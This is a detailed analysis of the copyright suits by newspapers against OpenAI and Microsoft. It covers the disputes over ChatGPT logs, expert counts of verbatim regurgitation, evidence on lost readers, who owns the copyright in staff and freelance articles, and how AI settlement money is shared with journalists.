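The publishers needed ChatGPT's logs to learn what ordinary users received. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the consolidated OpenAI litigation, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had opposed such an order, arguing that users own their conversations and should be able to erase them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed to by both sides, ended the continuing duty as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved.

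OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say they asked for 120 million from between December 2022 and November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove details that could identify users and then hand over the whole sample.

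OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to Judge Stein. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' own expert that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations would contain relevant output. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the company's privacy concern a pretext. Wang refused to change her order, and Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026. He gave less weight to the privacy of conversations that users had voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI.

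The expert's estimate is also the best argument for a large sample, because it implies between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations in 20 million. At that rate, the publishers could have expected to find about one at most in a sample of 20,000.

OpenAI delivered a first version in December 2025, but it had 19 billion redactions and Wang called it "unusable". A more readable version arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before evidence collection ended.

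### The accusation that OpenAI hid evidence

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the logs. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after Wang's order, and compressed tens of billions more into a form nobody could search. They also say it destroyed almost all the logs from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

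The second accusation concerns search tools. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. In May 2025 an employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that its systems had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content. The publishers say that when they questioned Monaco for a second time in April 2026, he described an internal programme called Project Giraffe. By their account, its staff had built tools to find the publishers' articles in training data and to test for regurgitation, and by June 2023 had also assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

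OpenAI had answered parts of this before the motion. It told the court that Giraffe addressed a different question from the one the publishers were asking, and that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample, so they were not a new source. It also said that the publishers had been able to inspect the dataset since April 2025.

OpenAI's statements about its full archive could have been accurate, because a tool that can search 78 million prepared conversations may well be unable to search tens of billions of compressed ones. Monaco's May 2025 declaration is harder to defend, because 78 million conversations is a large dataset. Much of his later testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how closely the publishers' description matches it.

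The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat substantial copying in ChatGPT's answers as established. Because that request was still pending in September, they sought summary judgment over chatbot answers and retrieval against Microsoft alone, PPC Land reported. If Stein grants the request, OpenAI will be unable to use its most quoted statistic, although a penalty for withholding evidence would not prove the statistic wrong.

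### What the experts counted

That statistic comes from an expert hired by OpenAI, who searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 word-for-word copies. OpenAI reports similarly low rates from the publishers' own experts. The last column of the table below shows every result on a common scale.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result | Per million conversations |
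|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Verbatim copies in 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 | 1.2 |
| Experts for the Times and Daily News group | Regurgitation of their articles | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | The same | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | The same | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| Expert for The Intercept | The same | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
| All sides' opening expert reports together | Alleged regurgitation in 108 million ChatGPT conversations | 68 | 0.6 |
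| Publishers' expert, as reported by Microsoft | At least 16 words shared with news articles, in 8.2 million selected Copilot logs | 59,545 | About 7,260 |

The publishers' rates differ partly because each expert looked for a different set of articles, and the Times has far more articles than The Intercept. The experts also seem to have searched different sets of conversations. The Intercept's expert must have searched more than the sample of 20 million conversations, because a rate of 0.000002 percent would mean less than half a conversation in that sample. The 108 million conversations probably consist of the sample, the 78 million from Project Giraffe and another 10 million that OpenAI had compiled.

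OpenAI gives no minimum length for the 24 copies. It says the longest passages anyone identified in the logs were 29 and 43 words. The 88 words about Boeing in The Seattle Times's complaint are more than twice as long as either. OpenAI's expert reviewed the 68 alleged copies and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them.

The Copilot figure is about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate, but the two are not comparable. The 8.2 million logs were chosen because they contained keywords connected with the publishers' websites, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. A random sample of Copilot conversations would almost certainly produce a much lower rate. Sixteen shared words can also be a single sentence or a quotation that many newspapers printed. Microsoft argues that its logs show little substantial copying,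 according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*.

Even so, 59,545 conversations is a large number, and it amounts to 0.7 percent of the logs that seemed most likely to involve the publishers' journalism. Those logs are arguably a more useful denominator for a newspaper than all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with news. How much of the matching text could replace an article depends on how long the passages are, and the 16-word threshold does not distinguish a copied sentence from a copied page.

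Microsoft also reports 24 matches with books in the 8.2 million logs, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 24. The logs were selected for their connection to news, so they are a weak test of how often Copilot copies books.

### Tests designed to force copying

OpenAI's expert also ran two experiments. In the first, he asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. In the second, he used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles, one from each news outlet, and recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their content. Nineteen articles are too few to support strong conclusions about millions, particularly if models memorise some articles far better than others.

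Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried more than 250 million prompts, some on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot access. OpenAI says the experts obtained partial copies of less than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles, and that these copies contained, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the article. For an 800-word story, 4.4 percent is about 35 words.

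OpenAI presents these percentages as proof that copying is rare even when the models are pushed to copy. But the Times alone claims about 6 million works, and 2.6 percent of those is more than 150,000. The true number may be lower, since OpenAI gives only an upper limit, but the models appear to have retained pieces of a great many articles. Exhibit J also shows that some copies are much longer than the average.

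### What the chat counts left out

The 20 million conversations came from the consumer version of ChatGPT. They excluded business customers' conversations and use through the API, which a company could use to build a news product outside ChatGPT. Most deleted chats were also unavailable. People trying to get around a paywall might be more likely than average to delete their chats, though no one has shown this.

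OpenAI also replaced some of the conversations the publishers had selected, more than a million because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 percent of the sample, or over two million, although their counts for the two groups suggest it was closer to 9 percent.

These substitutions probably matter less than the publishers suggest. Suppose two million conversations were replaced, and the missing ones were ten times as likely as the rest to contain a copy. If all 24 known copies came from the other 18 million, the original sample would have contained about 51. The rate would double to 2.5 per million conversations, which is still very low.

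The treatment of RAG is a more serious problem. The publishers say that the replacements left too few RAG conversations in the sample, and that the other 88 million conversations contain none. The larger dataset therefore mainly tests what models remember from training and provides almost no evidence about how ChatGPT handles an article it has just fetched.

Redactions could also have hidden some copies. The second version still masks the publishers' names and web addresses, which the publishers say hampered their searches. News stories are full of personal names, so software that removed names to protect users might have broken copied passages into pieces too short to detect.

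### What 1.2 copies per million would mean

Because the rate is based on only 24 copies, its plausible range would be roughly 0.8 to 1.8 copies per million conversations even if the sample were random.

OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If a billion people each had one ChatGPT conversation a week, a rate of 1.2 copies per million conversations would produce 1,200 copies a week, or about 62,000 a year. With ten conversations each, the annual total would be about 620,000. If those copies were spread evenly over the 10.8 million works in the older news cases, each work would be copied once every 17 to 170 years. But the copies would probably be concentrated on well-known articles that appeared many times in the training data.

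Both sides can therefore cite the same rate, OpenAI to argue that the problem is rare and the publishers to argue that it is large. The low rate matters most for claims over ChatGPT's answers. It suggests that very few people use ChatGPT to read old articles word for word, and that a newspaper may have to search hard for an infringing answer given to a real customer. A few strong examples would help The Seattle Times and Newsday more than an estimate of the total, since each newspaper has to prove that particular articles were copied.

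The rate at which ChatGPT reproduces articles does not settle whether OpenAI copied them for training, because that copying does not depend on what ChatGPT later repeats. OpenAI does cite the low rate to argue that the copying was fair. To prove training, the publishers compare their articles with OpenAI's datasets. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only for articles where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the dataset's version and the two versions share a run of 16 words. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were used in training.

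### Answers that paraphrase

A search for matching words will miss an answer that paraphrases a whole article. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) looked for such answers in Canada by asking several companies' models about 140 specific articles with web search switched on. Every model produced answers that covered enough of the reporting that many readers would rarely need to visit the source. About 52 percent of the answers linked to at least one Canadian website, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text.

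The models also covered paywalled stories. They usually found a free version from another outlet, but the records show that they sometimes cited the paywalled URL directly. This gives some support to Newsday's allegation about its paywall, although citing a URL does not prove that the model read the full article.

The Canadian researchers chose the articles and asked about them, so their results show what the models can do, not how often users ask for it. The publishers in the older cases listed tools that people had built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". The names hint at demand, but they aren't evidence that the tools work or that many people use them.

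Paraphrase is probably a greater commercial threat to a newspaper than word-for-word copying, although copyright gives much less protection against it.

### Whether readers stopped visiting

OpenAI's main evidence on lost readers comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often people visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. He had too little individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but produced no measurements of their own.

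Following individuals is a better method than comparing total traffic before and after ChatGPT's launch, because many other things changed in the same years. But early adopters may differ from other people, and a modest loss is hard to detect among occasional readers. Visits are also an imperfect measure of harm to a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. Goldfarb did not study The Seattle Times or Newsday.

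OpenAI adds that The New York Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5 percent that year. Both companies could still have been harmed if they would otherwise have grown faster. Ziff Davis has since written down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell, PPC Land reported. The New York Times is also a poor guide to regional papers because it sells to readers across the country and abroad.

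The publishers have some evidence from Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis websites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search results. These records are more relevant than most of the public research because they concern a defendant's own product, but the size of the difference is redacted.

They also cite a comparison by the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. He said that by June 2025, Google was copying 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI was copying 1,500. Cloudflare's published figure for OpenAI in mid-2025 was lower, at 1,091. Both ratios show that OpenAI sends publishers very few visitors for the number of pages it copies, but they don't measure how many ChatGPT users would otherwise have visited a newspaper.

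### How much of the evidence concerns Google

The most widely cited study of lost clicks is about Google, which The Seattle Times and Newsday are not suing. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of 68,879 Google searches made that March by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

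Pew did not assign the summaries at random. Google shows them more often for questions, and a question with a short factual answer might have led to few clicks anyway. PPC Land mentions a later randomised study that avoids this problem. It found that Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. The basic finding that fewer people go on to the source when a search page answers their question therefore looks sound.

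The Seattle Times and Newsday cite a 47 percent fall in search traffic for mid-sized publishers and a 22 percent fall for large ones. The percentages match two years of data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for news websites. It is unclear which group the two newspapers belong to. The Seattle Times has 6 million monthly visitors, which implies at least 200,000 page views a day. That could well make it a large publisher in a dataset that includes many small local sites, so the relevant figure for the paper might be 22 percent.

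Google accounts for most search traffic, so most of this decline must have happened there. Possible causes include its AI summaries, changes to its rankings and the growth of social video. ChatGPT could be responsible for some of the decline if people ask it questions they used to type into Google, but the totals don't show how many people do this. Microsoft's Bing has a much smaller share of the search market.

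The Google research helps the newspapers show that direct answers, which ChatGPT and Copilot also give, can reduce visits. It does not measure how many readers those two products took from The Seattle Times or Newsday. The newspapers could supply better evidence from their own records, for example by comparing subscriptions and visits for the kinds of story that chatbots summarise well with those for the kinds they handle badly.

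### The withdrawn study

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI asked the court in the older litigation to strike a study because the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. According to OpenAI, the court granted the motion on 6 October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study, which OpenAI calls one of the key studies they had cited. In its public account, OpenAI does not name the study or say whether it concerned copying, lost readers or something else.

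Undisclosed funding hides from the judge a reason to examine a result more closely, though it does not make the result false. Paying for research is normal in litigation, and OpenAI paid Goldfarb, but it disclosed the payment.

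## Who owns a newspaper article and who receives the AI money

If The Seattle Times and Newsday win, the damages will go to the two companies. In their complaint, they accuse the AI products of plagiarising "the creative output of working journalists", but no journalist is a plaintiff and the newspapers ask for nothing on their staff's behalf. Generally, only someone who owns rights in a work can sue for infringement, and reporters do not own the articles they write for an employer.

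### Staff articles

An article that an employee writes as part of the job is a work made for hire. Copyright law treats the employer as its author, so the newspaper owns the copyright without the reporter having to transfer it. The reporter owns the copyright only if the newspaper and the reporter agree to that in a signed document.

The reporters behind The Seattle Times's Boeing coverage therefore cannot sue OpenAI over the 88 words that one of its models allegedly reproduced. They also cannot license the article to another AI company or use copyright to block a settlement.

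A newspaper that owns its reporters' work can also put it through AI itself. The McClatchy chain uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage stories for particular audiences, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). At one of its papers, the Sacramento Bee, the union ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026. Reporters there withhold their bylines from the repackaged stories, but they cannot use copyright to stop McClatchy from producing them.

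Book authors are in a much stronger position because they usually keep the copyright and license it to a publisher for royalties. That is why authors could lead the case against Anthropic.

### Freelance articles and the Tasini case

A freelancer's newspaper article is a work made for hire only if the paper commissioned it and both sides agreed in a signed document that it is one. Otherwise the freelancer owns the copyright until transferring it in writing.

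An issue of a newspaper is a collective work, and the copyright in the whole issue is separate from the copyright in each contribution. Without a written transfer, Section 201(c) of the copyright statute presumes that the publisher may use a freelancer's article only in the original issue, in a revision of it or in a later issue of the same newspaper. The evening edition of a morning paper would count as a revision.

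Newsday was a defendant in the leading case on this rule, *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001). Six freelancers, including Jonathan Tasini, sued over 21 articles they had written between 1990 and 1993 for The New York Times, Newsday and Sports Illustrated. Newsday had published eight of them. The publishers had supplied the text of the articles to the Nexis database without the freelancers' agreement and without paying them extra.

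The publishers argued that a database containing all the articles from an issue was a revision of that issue. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a person searching the database saw each article without the pages that had surrounded it. Microfilm was different because it preserved the whole page.

The publishers had warned that a ruling against them would leave holes in the historical record. Ginsburg replied that writers and publishers could agree on a licence, and that courts did not have to order the articles' removal. The New York Times nevertheless removed many freelance articles from electronic archives, and offered to restore them if the writers gave up their claims to payment. Thousands of other freelancers joined a class action over similar databases. The suit was settled, but the freelancers did not receive their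 money, about $9 million in total, until 2018.

The freelancers won in court, but by 2001 the ruling mostly affected older articles, because large publishers had begun requiring freelancers to sign over electronic rights in the mid-1990s. Contracts that took all rights, or declared the article a work made for hire, became common.

Freelancers who assign their copyright can generally cancel the assignment after 35 years, so a writer who signed over an article in 1995 could recover the rights starting in 2030. This right does not apply to works made for hire, such as staff reporters' articles.

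### Freelance and wire stories in the two archives

The reasoning in *Tasini* fits AI training well. OpenAI collected articles for WebText from individual web pages, so the dataset, like Nexis, does not preserve the newspaper issue. If The Seattle Times or Newsday has only the limited rights in a freelancer's article that section 201(c) gives a publisher, it could not have licensed the article to OpenAI for training and cannot recover damages for OpenAI's failure to buy that licence.

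The claim would belong to the freelancer, and the newspaper's registration might not cover the article. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held that Condé Nast's registrations of Allure magazine did not cover a freelancer's columns, because Condé Nast had not acquired all the rights to them.

In *Tasini* (2001), Newsday defended the use of freelancers' articles in a database without their permission. Newsday has since changed owners, and it now objects to OpenAI's use of its articles in a dataset.

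The newspapers say in the complaint that they own the works on their lists, but they do not describe their freelance contracts. A registration made within five years of publication creates a presumption of ownership, so OpenAI would need evidence to challenge their claim to a particular article. If the lists include freelance work from before the mid-1990s, that work is the most likely to cause difficulty.

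News agency stories are probably a bigger problem, because regional papers publish so many and the agency ordinarily keeps the copyright. The newspapers' complaint contains another likely example besides the Puerto Rico and Kate Spade passages. The newspapers cite an article on The Seattle Times's website by Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press technology reporter, to support a statement about OpenAI's planned share sale. Newsday's terms of service list "licensors and suppliers" among the possible owners of what it publishes.

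How ownership affects damages depends on how the court counts works. If it makes one award per article, the newspapers recover nothing for a freelance or agency story they do not own. If it makes one award per issue, one infringed staff article could be enough for the award, and who owns the other stories would matter much less.

Microsoft paid for jobs at The Seattle Times in 2021, but the paper employed the journalists and therefore owns their articles, unless the grant agreement contains an unusual term. Microsoft could therefore have to defend itself against a claim that it copied articles it had funded.

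### European publishers that share AI income

In 2019 the European Union gave press publishers a right over the online use of their publications, known as a neighbouring right, which is separate from the copyright in each article. Article 15 of the directive that created it also entitles the articles' writers to an "appropriate share" of what publishers earn from the right. A staff reporter can therefore have a legal claim to some of the money even if the employer controls the article.

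Countries have set that share differently. German law gives authors at least a third of the publisher's income from the right, while Italian law gives them between 2 and 5 percent of the compensation. France requires an "appropriate and equitable" share and leaves publishers and unions to negotiate the figure. When Google reached an agreement with French newspaper publishers, the culture minister promised to ensure journalists received a fair part of the payments, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

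Le Monde, which licenses its content to OpenAI, has the best-known arrangement. It committed 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue to journalists, with no cap, according to Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*, a summary of Nieman Lab's reporting. Some other French publishers pay each member of the newsroom a fixed several hundred euros a year.

A percentage is worth more if the publisher signs larger deals. A fixed sum lets staff check that they have received the right amount without seeing the publisher's contract with the AI company.

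It is less clear which revenue Le Monde's 25 percent applies to. The French law firm DDG says the income from the OpenAI agreement includes "a share of neighboring rights", part of which will go to editorial staff. The 25 percent could therefore apply to only part of the licence revenue. If so, a publisher could reduce the staff's share by attributing more of the price to something else, such as technical services. Journalists negotiating a similar agreement would need to define carefully which revenue their percentage applies to.

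American publishers have no equivalent neighbouring right, and the Copyright Office declined to recommend one in its 2022 study. An American staff journalist who wants a share has to get it through a contract or persuade legislators to require it.

### What American unions have obtained

Briefly reported that most American newsroom unions had neither seen their employers' AI licences nor negotiated a share of the revenue. In September 2025, Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main American union for newspaper journalists, wrote in the NewsGuild's *In France, AI profits go to reporters* that the union had raised revenue sharing in several negotiations but that companies refused to provide "basic details" of their deals. By then, 43 of the union's contracts contained some protection against AI, such as limits on job losses or rules for labelling AI-generated material.

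After The Atlantic licensed its work to OpenAI, dozens of unionised employees signed a letter objecting to how the magazine was handling AI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. They wanted a say in how AI affected their work and "a meaningful proposal on AI" in contract talks, Dupré reported in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*. In the published parts of the letter, they do not ask for a percentage of the licence fee.

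No public evidence has surfaced that journalists at Vox Media, which also has an OpenAI licence, or at Ziff Davis received a share. Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI, so its staff would first need a claim to the lawsuit's proceeds, and a clause about licence fees might not cover those.

The union at The New York Times has made the clearest demand for money, asking for a share of licensing revenue. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals at a bargaining session on 27 April 2026. Money is at stake because the Times has a licence with Amazon.

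The Times's managers are reluctant to put some AI rules into a contract because they want to be able to adapt as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, an executive at ProPublica, similarly argued that it was too early to make firm promises lasting several years. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about particular tools but a weak one to sharing revenue, because a percentage works however the technology develops.

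Unions have had more success with job protection. Time, another OpenAI licensee, agreed a three-year contract with just over 50 journalists in May 2026. In its announcement, the union emphasised AI protections, higher minimum salaries and raises of 8.75 to 11 percent over the contract (NewsGuild of NY, 2026). Licence income may have helped pay for the raises, but that would not give staff a claim to any particular part of it.

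McClatchy's journalists in Washington and Idaho also won AI protections and guaranteed raises after a spring strike, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026).

The NewsGuild also supported the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill to help publishers bargain with large technology platforms, but only when the bill directed 70 percent of licensing revenue to journalists. Congress did not pass the bill.

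In *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, the technologist Ben Werdmuller notes that the Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract requires Hollywood studios to notify writers in writing when they intend to train models on their work, and gives the writers a right to discuss compensation. Similar terms could help newsrooms. They would not guarantee payment, but a newsroom union would at least know that there was a deal to negotiate over.

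### Contract talks at The Seattle Times and Newsday

The Seattle Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft while negotiating with its own newsroom over pay and AI. The talks cover 170 newsroom staff, as well as workers in other departments, according to *Seattle Times* (2026) in The STAND, a labour movement publication. The STAND reported in May that management had rejected the union's proposals to prevent layoffs caused by AI. The union also alleged that managers had said "journalism doesn't mean journalists".

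In June the union accused the company of bargaining in bad faith because it had not made a wage offer since receiving the union's proposal in March. The company responded with its own charge, The STAND reported in *Seattle Times files ULP against workers* (2026). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such disputes, lists the company's allegation in *19 CB 389472* as refusal to bargain or bad-faith bargaining. The charges alone do not establish that either side bargained in bad faith.

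On 30 September, less than four weeks after The Seattle Times filed its copyright suit, about 60 people picketed near its office. It was the paper's first big labour action in decades, according to *Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay* (Pauli, 2026). The company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said this left copy editors, photographers and others unprotected, as reported in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026).

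The union also objected to a wage offer that it said would raise most workers' pay by less than 2 percent, or $48 per paycheck before tax, when inflation was 4.4 percent. Seattle Gay News' *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages* (2026) quotes several picketers on pay and job security, but none on the lawsuit.

Searches found no statement by the Seattle union about the suit, and no report that it had demanded a share of the proceeds from the suit or from future AI licences. The reports do not include the union's full proposals, so it may have made such a demand privately, but its public campaign has focused on keeping jobs and raising wages.

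It is unconfirmed whether Newsday's union has taken a position on the suit or has a contract that mentions AI income. Newsday has an internal policy that forbids employees to use generative AI to create original material for publication. The newspapers cite that policy in their complaint to show their editorial standards, and they don't mention pay when discussing it.

### How authors and publishers divided the Anthropic settlement

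The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* had to divide payments for books in which both an author and a publisher held rights. For most trade and university press books, the default was an equal split, though they could claim a different division if their contract called for one. At roughly $3,000 a book, an equal split gives each side about $1,500 before legal fees and costs. Textbooks and other educational works had no default split because their contracts vary so much. A self-published author, who held all the rights, could claim the full amount.

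Disputes arose over books whose rights had returned to the author because the book had gone out of print or the contract had ended. Werdmuller writes that many publishers kept the settlement money for these books instead of passing it on, but he does not name the publishers or say how many books were involved.

The date the rights returned can also matter. A claim for past infringement normally belongs to whoever owned the right when the copying happened, and Anthropic downloaded the pirated libraries in 2021 and 2022. A publisher whose contract ended in 2015 would have no obvious basis for keeping the money, but one whose contract ended in 2024 might, depending on what the two sides had agreed.

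If The Seattle Times and Newsday settled with OpenAI, their staff journalists could not expect a similar split. Book authors could claim half because they had kept rights in their books or were owed royalties, whereas an employer owns the whole copyright in a staff article. Freelancers who kept their rights would not automatically receive anything either, because the suit is not a class action and does not cover them. Such a settlement should leave their claims intact, but they would have to pursue OpenAI themselves.

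### A hypothetical $10 million award

Suppose The Seattle Times and Newsday won $10 million, spent 30 percent of it on legal costs, and agreed to split a quarter of the rest equally among 300 journalists. These figures are illustrative, and neither newspaper is known to have agreed to such a split.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Award | $10 million |
| Legal costs | $3 million |
| Remainder | $7 million |
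| Journalists' quarter | $1.75 million |
| Each of 300 journalists | About $5,833 |
| Kept by the newspapers | $5.25 million |

If the newspapers calculated the quarter before deducting legal costs, each journalist would receive about $8,333. Who qualifies could matter more. Many of the articles in OpenAI's older datasets are from 2018 or earlier, and some of their writers have probably left. Adding 600 former journalists to the original calculation would cut each payment to about $1,944. The newspapers could instead pay according to whose articles OpenAI copied, but they would need to establish who wrote each article and decide how to pay editors and photographers.

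A one-off payment of $5,833 would be useful to a Seattle Times journalist but a poor substitute for a raise. If the paper pays its staff every two weeks, the $48 increase that the union considered inadequate comes to $1,248 a year, which would add up to more than $5,833 within five years.

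## Whether newsroom lawsuits give journalists a fair deal

In September 2026, soon after The Seattle Times and Newsday sued, the technologist Ben Werdmuller asked whether publishers that accuse AI companies of theft treat their own writers fairly. In *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, he argued that such suits protect corporate interests and that journalists benefit only indirectly. He doesn't oppose the suits, and thinks newsrooms should both protect themselves and look after the people who create their value.

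Werdmuller was senior director of technology at the investigative newsroom ProPublica until the end of July and was due to start a journalism fellowship at Stanford in September, according to *My next experiment* (2026). Hendrix reported that ProPublica later filed a brief supporting the publishers in the older OpenAI cases. ProPublica also joined the Lenfest AI programme, which OpenAI and Microsoft support, and quoted Werdmuller welcoming the two engineers it chose for the programme. His former employer therefore has ties to both sides, but he left before the newspapers sued and has no obvious stake in their case.

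### Werdmuller's argument

Werdmuller says AI companies are "strip-mining culture". He writes that they take work that people with few resources often produce independently, and use it to improve models controlled by large technology companies.

He doubts that stronger copyright would help those people much. He takes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to market dilution seriously, and worries that wider copyright would mainly benefit large rights holders such as Disney. He also wants people to remain free to analyse and index creative work, as search engines do. He argues that democracy needs reporting, but not necessarily the companies that produce it today.

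Most journalists do not own their articles, so licence fees and damages pass from one company to another. The money may keep the journalists' employer in business, but they have no claim to it. One commentator calls this "effectively a trickle-down benefit" and therefore proposes changing employment contracts, the systems for licensing work online and the law.

The worry about Disney applies to only part of the newspapers' case. A court would extend copyright by accepting the market dilution argument, but not by holding OpenAI liable for the Boeing passage, because copyright has always covered an author's wording. Werdmuller largely agrees, since he regards verbatim output as plagiarism. Requiring a licence for all training would extend copyright much further, and Disney could use that rule as easily as two regional newspapers could.

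Two of his legal points are weaker. He raises the objection that a model's output comes from probability, not an intention to copy, but a company can infringe copyright without intending to. He also describes training on material obtained outside a licence's terms as "unambiguous theft", though breaking a website's terms may breach a contract without infringing copyright.

### The Anthropic payments

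Werdmuller's main example of money not reaching writers is the Anthropic settlement. He correctly describes the ruling behind it but overstates the $1.5 billion payment as "billions".

More seriously, he claims that many publishers kept the money, even for books whose rights had returned to the author. They could not have kept any by September, because the settlement administrator had not yet paid anyone. The administrator was still preparing the first payments in early November, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

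In September, authors received notices showing who else had claimed a share of the money. Many found that a publisher had claimed half or all of it for a book it no longer had rights to. Others found a publisher claiming everything for a book still in print, where the default was an equal split. Writer Beware collected authors' complaints about roughly 50 publishers and imprints.

Many of these claims seem to have been mistakes. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form, and HarperCollins corrected its claims on books whose rights had reverted. But some wrong claims remained in November, and authors had to find and challenge them. According to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), the administrator will not release the money for a disputed book until the claimants agree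 or a court-appointed official decides. A former publisher may have a valid claim if its rights ended after 10 August 2022, the later of Anthropic's two download dates.

Journalists are in a position closer to that of textbook authors than novelists. Educational publishers often own the whole copyright, and many of their contracts do not mention infringement damages. Many of these publishers are therefore dividing the settlement money by royalty rate, so an author with a 10 percent royalty would receive 10 percent and the publisher 90. Staff reporters earn no royalties, so the same reasoning would leave them with nothing.

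Werdmuller's example therefore supports a narrower point than the one he makes. The settlement gives writers with a legal claim a procedure for contesting a publisher's share, but staff journalists at The Seattle Times and Newsday would have no such claim.

### Why journalists might want their employers to win

The best reply to Werdmuller is that reporters are already paid for their work. A newspaper pays their salaries whether or not a story attracts subscribers, and it takes the copyright in return. If chatbots draw readers away, those salaries are at risk. The nine Alden papers that sued in November 2025 alleged that AI products reduce their traffic and their revenue from advertising and subscriptions, CJR reported. Reporters have good reason to want their employers to stop such losses, even if they receive no share of the damages.

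Only the copyright owner can sue, and even a reporter who owns the copyright would find a lawsuit harder to bear than a newspaper company would. Charles Graeber, one of the three main plaintiffs in the Anthropic case, spent more than two years on it and turned down work. "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically," he said in WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

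Spending an award on reporting could also produce more journalism than paying bonuses would. In the earlier example of a $10 million award, $7 million would be left after legal costs. That would pay for 21 reporters for three years, at the cost per job of Microsoft's 2021 gift to The Seattle Times. If the newspapers first gave a quarter of the $7 million to their journalists, the rest would pay for about 16 reporters. A reporter worried about layoffs might reasonably prefer the five extra jobs to a single payment of $5,833.

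The newspapers would not have to spend an award on their newsrooms. They make no such commitment in their complaint, and as private companies they could use the money to repay debts or reward their owners. The Seattle Times has a good record, since it put the proceeds of its land sales back into the paper. But money spent on the paper does not have to go to reporters, and the Times's union says management has rejected proposals to prevent layoffs caused by AI.

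The salary argument does not apply to freelancers, who would gain only if the newspapers bought more articles or paid more for them. It also does not apply to former employees, who may have written many of the articles in OpenAI's older datasets.

On balance, staff journalists have good reasons to hope that their employers win, but those reasons do not justify denying journalists a say over the money. The newspapers could promise to spend part of any award on reporting jobs, much as The Seattle Times did with Microsoft's gift.

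### Where writers' groups stand

Writers' organisations disagree about the older cases against OpenAI. The two Writers Guilds of America, which represent writers in film, television and digital media, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a joint brief supporting the plaintiffs, Hendrix reported. PEN America, which defends writers' free expression, also supports the plaintiffs. Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, supports OpenAI and Microsoft, as does Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet.

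A union can support a publisher against a technology company and then demand a share from the publisher without contradicting itself, as the NewsGuild did over the bill on bargaining with technology platforms. A fairer split between publishers and writers would not satisfy critics of wider copyright, who object that too many uses of a work might need permission.

### Contracts like the screenwriters'

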